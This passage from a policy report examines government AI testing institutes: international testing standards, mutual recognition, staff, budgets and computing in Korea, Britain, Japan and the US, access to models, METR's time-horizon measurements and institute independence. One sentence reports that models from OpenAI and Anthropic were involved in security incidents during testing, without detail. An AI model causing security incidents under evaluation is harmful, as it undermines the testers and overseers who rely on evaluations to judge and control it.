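Its most useful advice, which addresses the problem the three teams had with the reading test, is that laboratories should always score answers in the same way but needn't always run the models in the same way. To compare two sets of instructions, a tester should keep everything else the same. To find the most a model can do, a tester may have to adapt the instructions to that model, and should then record every change and its effect. The guidance also recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which would have exposed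 the lenient judge in Japan's data.

The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, studies of how much AI helps a human user, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't explain how to design a new test or interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what is specific to testing agents. These areas matter most for frontier models. The members plan to work on agents next.

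Countries can agree on method without having the same interests. NIST said in February that the American center would use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement. Much of the network's guidance builds on NIST's draft, which gives American testers an advantage. But a rule such as "report your uncertainty" applies equally to American and Chinese models.

### How Korea's proposal became an international document

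The network's guidance is an agreement between ten members. A wider agreement usually goes through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. In November 2025, ISO and IEC published *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2).

The idea came from Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at Korea's ETRI. According to ETRI, he developed the document over five years with Stuart Reid, a software testing expert, and the two served as its editors. The work fell between the committees for AI and software engineering, so they set up a joint group. Two Korean research projects on testing AI medical devices paid for ETRI's part. This kind of long-term work suits a public institute, though it wasn't entirely separate from business, since Reid's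 consulting company is an ETRI start-up.

When the experts in such a group have a draft, the participating countries comment on it and the editors revise it. The final draft then goes to a vote. Each country has one vote, however large its AI industry, and its standards body decides how to cast it after consulting companies, academics and officials. A technical specification like this one needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A full international standard also requires that no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. ISO/IEC held the vote on the final draft from 9 June to 4 August 2025.

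Countries can vote for a method without trying it first, so a successful vote shows that they are willing to use the method, but not that it gives the same result in every laboratory. Measuring how well laboratories agree still requires a comparison like those the network runs.

### What the specification requires

The specification adapts an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Its basic rule is that testers should first work out what could go wrong with a system, then decide which risks matter most and choose their tests accordingly. They also have to follow the older standards' rules on how to plan, carry out and document tests.

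Suppose a bank wants to test a system that decides who gets a loan. Ordinary software testing would check that the program runs and calculates repayments correctly. The specification adds tests of the data, which might show that few past borrowers were under 25, and tests of the trained model before the bank connects it to anything else. Further tests check for unfair results for particular groups, for small changes to an application that cause the model to make a wrong decision, and for "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as the economy changes and the data becomes outdated.

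ETRI expects laboratories to use the document when they certify AI systems, and says it provides a basis for the tests that Korean and European law require for high-risk AI, though ETRI has an interest in promoting its own work. The document is a useful checklist and gives testers a common vocabulary, but it leaves the hardest parts of testing a frontier model to other documents in the series. Jeon is also editing one on red-teaming, which ETRI aims to finish in December 2027. Another covers AI that generates text, and a third will deal with benchmarks. Until laboratories agree on rules for these matters, two of them could probably follow the specification and still report refusal rates of 78 and 90 per cent.

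### Japan's contribution on safety functions

Japan's AIST influenced another international document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent injury. The document covers both AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera that stops a cutting machine, and conventional safety systems that protect people from AI-controlled machines.

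AIST's *Comments on the second draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a letter to NIST from the institute's AI quality team, states that the draft of TR 5469 included some of the team's results. It doesn't specify which, so the size of the team's contribution is unclear. ISO and IEC published the document in 2024 as a technical report, which can describe good methods but can't set requirements. That was sensible because engineers hadn't yet agreed on what to require. Through the report, AIST's work with Japanese manufacturers could also reach engineers who would never read a Japanese guideline.

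### Accepting another country's test

In its letter, AIST also warned that developers would struggle to sell their products worldwide unless regions gave roughly similar advice. Mutual recognition goes further, because one country agrees to accept another's tests so that a manufacturer doesn't have to pay for the same test twice.

For ordinary products, acceptance depends on a chain of checks. Suppose a laboratory in Korea tests a phone charger. A Korean accreditation body has already examined the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against the standard ISO 17025. Accreditation bodies from other countries have examined the Korean body and agreed to treat its decisions as equivalent to their own. A British importer can then rely on the Korean test report. British law still determines whether the charger may go on sale, because the agreement covers only the quality of the test.

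All this depends on accurate instruments. Since 1999, national metrology institutes have had their own arrangement for accepting each other's calibrations. They send the same object, such as a metal weight, from one institute to the next and publish each institute's measurement. Anyone can then see whether an institute's result differs from the others by more than its stated uncertainty.

AI testers have no equivalent of the metal weight. Chemists use reference materials, such as water with a certified amount of lead, and a laboratory that measures the wrong amount knows it has a problem. An open-weight model could serve as a reference because every laboratory can download the same file, but nobody knows its "true" refusal rate, which depends on the prompts, the software that runs the model and the definition of a refusal. Closed models are even less suitable because a company can change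 or withdraw them at any time.

It would be easier to certify a set of answers. Experts from several countries could agree on the correct verdict for, say, 2,000 answers in various languages, and leave out those they couldn't agree on. Each laboratory would then run its own judge on the set and publish how many unacceptable answers the judge missed. The set would have to stay secret, or developers could train their judges on it, and the experts would have to replace it as models began to produce new kinds of answers. This would check only the scoring, but scoring has been one of the largest sources of error in the joint exercises.

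Accreditation has a similar problem. An accreditation body can check that an AI tester keeps good records and employs competent people. To accredit a particular method, it also needs evidence that the method works and gives stable results, but a test may become too easy for new models before anyone has collected that evidence. One solution would be to accredit the procedure for designing, checking and scoring tests, and let the questions change.

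Mutual recognition also requires each country to be able to run its own tests, and the network's members differ widely in that ability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) describes the ten-language exercise as "extractive collaboration" from Kenya's point of view. Singapore ran the models and built the scoring tools, while Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, apparently without direct access to the models. "Extractive" seems harsh for a shared research project whose results anyone can read, and in the next exercise Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own and the tools for them. But the weakness behind the criticism is real. Both models were open-weight, so Kenya probably lacked computers and staff more than permission. With a closed frontier model, most members would lack permission too, and would have to trust the few institutes that had access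 because they could not repeat the test.

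## What holds government institutes back?

Many institutes lack people, money and computers, as well as permission to test closed models. Even a well-funded institute's tests can become inadequate for new models, or ministers and companies can have too much influence over its work.

### Staff and pay

In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a member of Korea's parliament, released figures on technical evaluators that measure different things in different countries, as the details in Kim Dong-won's *Major Countries Strengthen AI Risk Testing* (2026) show. The figures, from the science ministry and Korea's AI Safety Institute, appeared to show six evaluators in Korea, 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain.

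| Country | Staff | What the number counts | Planned staff | 2026 budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators in the institute's testing office | No target given | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | "Related" staff | 80 | About 23 |
| Japan | 31 | "Related" staff | 60 in 2026, 200 in the long run | Over 80 |
| Britain | About 200 | Everyone at the institute | No target given | About 122 |

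The fairest comparison for Korea's six is the British institute's technical staff, who number just over 100 according to the science ministry's annual report for 2025–26. The comparison is still rough, because some of those 100 do research instead of testing models. The American number is also uncertain, since Japan's safety institute counted about 60 people at the American center in March.

Korea's six evaluators test whether models help with cyber attacks, whether they give out dangerous biological information and whether users can get past their safeguards. Six is still very few people for three subjects. If two people work on each, one resignation halves a team.

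Low public pay makes such teams hard to expand. In July 2026 Korea's science ministry set up a separate unit to build public AI services in-house. It advertised for 26 specialists and selected 11, but four withdrew, so it expects to appoint seven. *Opposition Seeks to Cut AI Innovation Unit's Entire Budget* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports that 23 of the 26 posts had a normal pay ceiling below 100 million won (about £54,000) a year. Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies made about 200 million with bonuses.

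The unit's budget was also too small for its plans. It set aside 686 million won for pay in 2026 and 2027 combined, enough to pay about seven people for one year at that ceiling. Opposition politicians then cited the empty posts to argue for cancelling the unit's entire 2027 budget. The unit doesn't test AI safety, and Korea's safety institute may find hiring easier because ETRI's staff aren't civil servants. But any institute that recruits under ordinary civil service rules could have the same trouble.

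Britain has made an exception for its AI institute. An advertisement for a technical post there, copied on Jobs Radar, says that most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 and that the post is outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists. The pay consists of a base salary and a technical allowance. The government contributes almost 29 per cent of the base salary to a pension but nothing on the allowance, so it can increase take-home pay by raising the allowance without raising its pension bill. AI companies still pay more, but even the bottom of this range is above the Korean ceiling.

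This kind of exemption is the most practical remedy, because a government can offer it to a hundred people without raising everyone else's pay. Lee wants Korea to amend its AI law so that the safety institute controls its own budget and hiring. Korea also plans steadier funding for salaries at government research institutes in its 2027 research budget, according to Jung Jong-oh's *Government R&D Budget Set at 39.4 Trillion Won* (2026). That should help the institutes keep staff, but it may not help them compete with companies for new hires.

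Higher pay won't produce more testers if nobody trains them. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, told Kim Dong-won that Korea has public training programmes for AI developers, chip engineers and security specialists, but none for people who check whether AI is reliable. Park's company sells such training, so he stands to gain from this argument, but the count of six evaluators is some evidence for it.

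### Money and computing

By Lee's figures, Britain's institute has about 14 times the budget of Korea's. Japan added money during the year, which raised its AI safety budget to about nine times Korea's, but its institute still had only 31 staff when Lee collected the figures. An institute can't turn a sudden budget increase into experienced testers within a few months.

Korea spends heavily on AI, but mostly to make it more capable. The science ministry's 2027 proposal would give 6.149 trillion won to models, computing and data. Safety and trust would get 27.4 billion won, which has to cover model testing, red-teaming, deepfake work and ethics studies. Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *Safety Budget Trails Performance and Infrastructure by 224 Times* that the ratio was 224 to one, up from 36 to one in 2024.

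That ratio makes the neglect look worse than it is. One project to buy servers with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without that project, the ratio would be about 84 to one. Safety spending would also grow by 36 per cent in a year. Testing a model normally costs far less than building it, so the two budgets needn't be close, and it is more useful to ask whether the testers have enough to do their job.

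Korea's National Assembly passed the national budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to Park Yoon-ho's *Record 825 Trillion Won Budget Passes National Assembly* (2026). The science ministry's AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won, according to Kim Dong-won's *Government to Pour 9.4 Trillion Won into AI* (2026). Kim does not list final funding for safety and trust separately, so the 27.4 billion won proposed for them may have changed within that total.

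Computing is a clearer weakness. Korea's institute uses five GPU servers, two of which it rents from a commercial cloud company. Lee's office says they aren't enough to test models with trillions of parameters properly. A rough calculation supports this. If each server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, it has 640 gigabytes in total. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so each copy needs two servers, and the institute could run only two copies at once. That might be enough for a short question-and-answer test, but tests of agents can need dozens of runs that each last hours.

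Britain's institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares those facilities with other researchers, so the amount doesn't show how much computing it gets. But priority matters a lot when a company allows only a few weeks for a test.

Korea could copy this arrangement cheaply by reserving some of the chips it is already buying. One per cent of the GPU project would be worth 38.5 billion won, more than the proposed budget for safety and trust. The chips would help most with open-weight models.

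Britain's institute has had more money, but its funding has been less predictable. *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025), from the ministry that then ran the institute, shows the institute's budget falling from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9 per cent cut before inflation. Spending on the National Measurement System would rise from £130 million to £145 million over the same period.

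The government changed course a year later, in October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. It promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would bring the institute's total funding to about £100 million a year. The increase is welcome, but managers can't offer long-term jobs if the money to fund them may come only after an accident. A smaller sum guaranteed for five years might be more useful to them.

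### Access by consent or by law

Kim Myung-joo, who directs Korea's institute, complained to Kim Dong-won in November that companies don't invite you to test their models just because you want to.

It is hard to know how often companies refuse access, because an institute that complains publicly may lose its chance to test the next model. The better-known cases involve partial access. For example, Anthropic let only one foreign body evaluate Claude Mythos and dropped the planned check on its computing.

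The UK's AI Security Institute still depends on agreements with developers for access. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (October 2026) described it as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. If the institute advised ministers to regulate, the rules would apply to the companies that give it access.

The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed these fines from August 2026. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test models, which could give national institutes a role. However, the power to evaluate models exists to check whether developers obey the Act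 and to investigate serious risks in Europe, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a test before release.

Korea is also considering new powers. In August 2026, Kim Seong-won and nine other members of parliament proposed a bill that would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, according to Ahn Se-jun's *More Than Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act* (2026). Managing a model could include testing it before release, but the institute would benefit only if the final law gave it a clear right to test models before release.

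Supporters of compulsory access argue that voluntary access is least reliable when a company expects a bad result. It also penalises cooperation, since a company that waits for a test may lose customers to one that doesn't. A tester with a legal right of access can also publish criticism without worrying that the company will refuse it access next time.

Opponents answer that a law can force a company to hand over a model but can't easily make its engineers helpful. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may explain how the model works, switch off its safeguards and warn the tester about problems they have already noticed. A company under compulsion might send only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer questions. It could also delay releasing the model in a small country, leaving the government without early access and citizens without the product.

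No country has used compulsory access long enough to show which side is right, but the two approaches can work together. A law could set a minimum, such as two weeks with the version of the model the company plans to sell, and voluntary agreements could add engineers' help and versions without safeguards. The minimum would matter only for companies that would otherwise refuse. The others would still have reason to cooperate because they want to know about their models' faults. A jurisdiction with a large market could enforce such a rule alone, while Korea or Britain would do better to agree on the same rule with several other countries. Skilled testers also help an institute get access, since a company gains little from testing that is unlikely to find anything.

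### Tests that go out of date

Like the British institute, METR measures progress with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR uses a rate of 50 per cent instead of the British institute's 80 per cent. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

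At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. Over the five years that Korea's ETRI spent on its document about testing AI, task length would grow about 100,000-fold, from one hour to around 50 years of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long, but a committee that starts listing difficult tasks today can't expect them to still be difficult when it finishes.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the measures of how long people take on each task, which sometimes come from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62. Such an error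 wouldn't change the growth rate, because it would multiply early and late horizons equally. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time too.

METR has coped with rapid progress by changing its tasks and keeping its basic method. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, used an updated task set and reported results from the old and new sets side by side. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole record stayed at about 196. Without both sets of results, someone comparing a new score with an old one might have mistaken part of this change for a sudden acceleration in AI. Even the new set contained few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and METR added much longer ones in November.

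Standards could follow the same approach. Countries would go through the slow process of agreeing on how to choose and time the human experts, how many times to run a model, how to treat failed attempts and how to state the uncertainty. The tasks would go in a separate collection that institutes could change without another international vote. Before retiring an old set of tasks, institutes would run the old and new sets on the same few models, so that results from different years stayed comparable.

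Institutes would have to write new tasks often. If the longest tasks in a new set are ten times the best model's current time horizon, models will catch up with them in about a year at the present rate. Replacing the tasks is expensive because experts have to be timed attempting them. Timing three experts on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work.

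AI can't yet take over the job of writing tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are weaker when answers can't be checked automatically, and it is hard to check automatically whether a test measures the right thing. Institutes therefore need a permanent team to write tests and can't just buy a test set once.

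Rapid progress also means that companies lose more by waiting for a test. Horizons grow by about 21 per cent a month, so a company that delays a release for a month gives up some of its lead over a competitor that doesn't. An institute can shorten the delay by preparing its tests and computers before the model arrives.

### Independence from ministers and companies

The British and American governments both renamed their AI institutes and changed their missions without passing a law. Companies influence institutes less directly, by supplying the models, some of the money and many of the jobs that staff may want next. A laboratory that depends on companies can start to treat them as clients, as Britain's privatised fire laboratory did.

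Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will need protection from dependence on the AI companies that support it. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The companies' help may be essential if it includes models and computing that the government can't get elsewhere. But the lab would be in a difficult position if it found that one of those models made biological weapons easier to build. The government could require the companies to commit their support for several years, with no right to withdraw it over a finding, and could publish the agreement.

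Publication rules are the most useful protection because they take effect before anyone knows whether a result is embarrassing. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a good starting point. METR let the company remove any non-public information from its October assessment, but kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew how much of the argument depended on evidence they couldn't check.

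A government institute could adopt this rule and add a deadline, such as publishing every evaluation within 90 days of a model's release. The company could remove trade secrets and the security services could remove details that would help an attacker, but neither could change the conclusion. If the whole report had to stay secret, the institute would still disclose that it existed. It would also list the companies that had refused a test.

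In November, the British institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister in a letter about the limits of safety methods. His office published the letter on the government's website, but a less willing prime minister could have kept it private. The directors would be safer with a written right to publish such warnings themselves.

Outside reviewers can look for problems that publication rules miss, such as a test that the institute quietly decided not to run. Britain's AI Security Institute says it already has a chair from outside government, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board of experts in national security and machine learning. But advisers who meet the directors regularly can lose their independence. A separate panel could examine a random sample of tests each year, including unpublished ones, and report to parliament. Its members would need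 security clearance and could have no financial stake in an AI company, so few people would qualify. Countries could add candidates by lending each other experts.

Fixed terms protect directors who have to report bad news. The American center lost one director within days of his appointment in April 2026. A law could give directors five-year terms and allow dismissal only for reasons such as misconduct, which the minister would have to state publicly. The government could still cut the institute's budget, so the funding should run for the same five years. Lee's proposal for Korea would give the institute legal independence and its own money and staff, but the science ministry could still influence it if the ministry chose the director and could dismiss him at will.

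Future jobs are harder to deal with, because an institute that banned its staff from joining AI companies would struggle to recruit. It could instead require them to stop testing a company's models once they begin job talks with it, and pay them to wait six months before starting the new job. Suppose ten people a year, each earning £105,000 at the institute, the middle of the British range, left for AI companies. Paying them to wait would cost about £525,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the institute's planned budget of £60 million.
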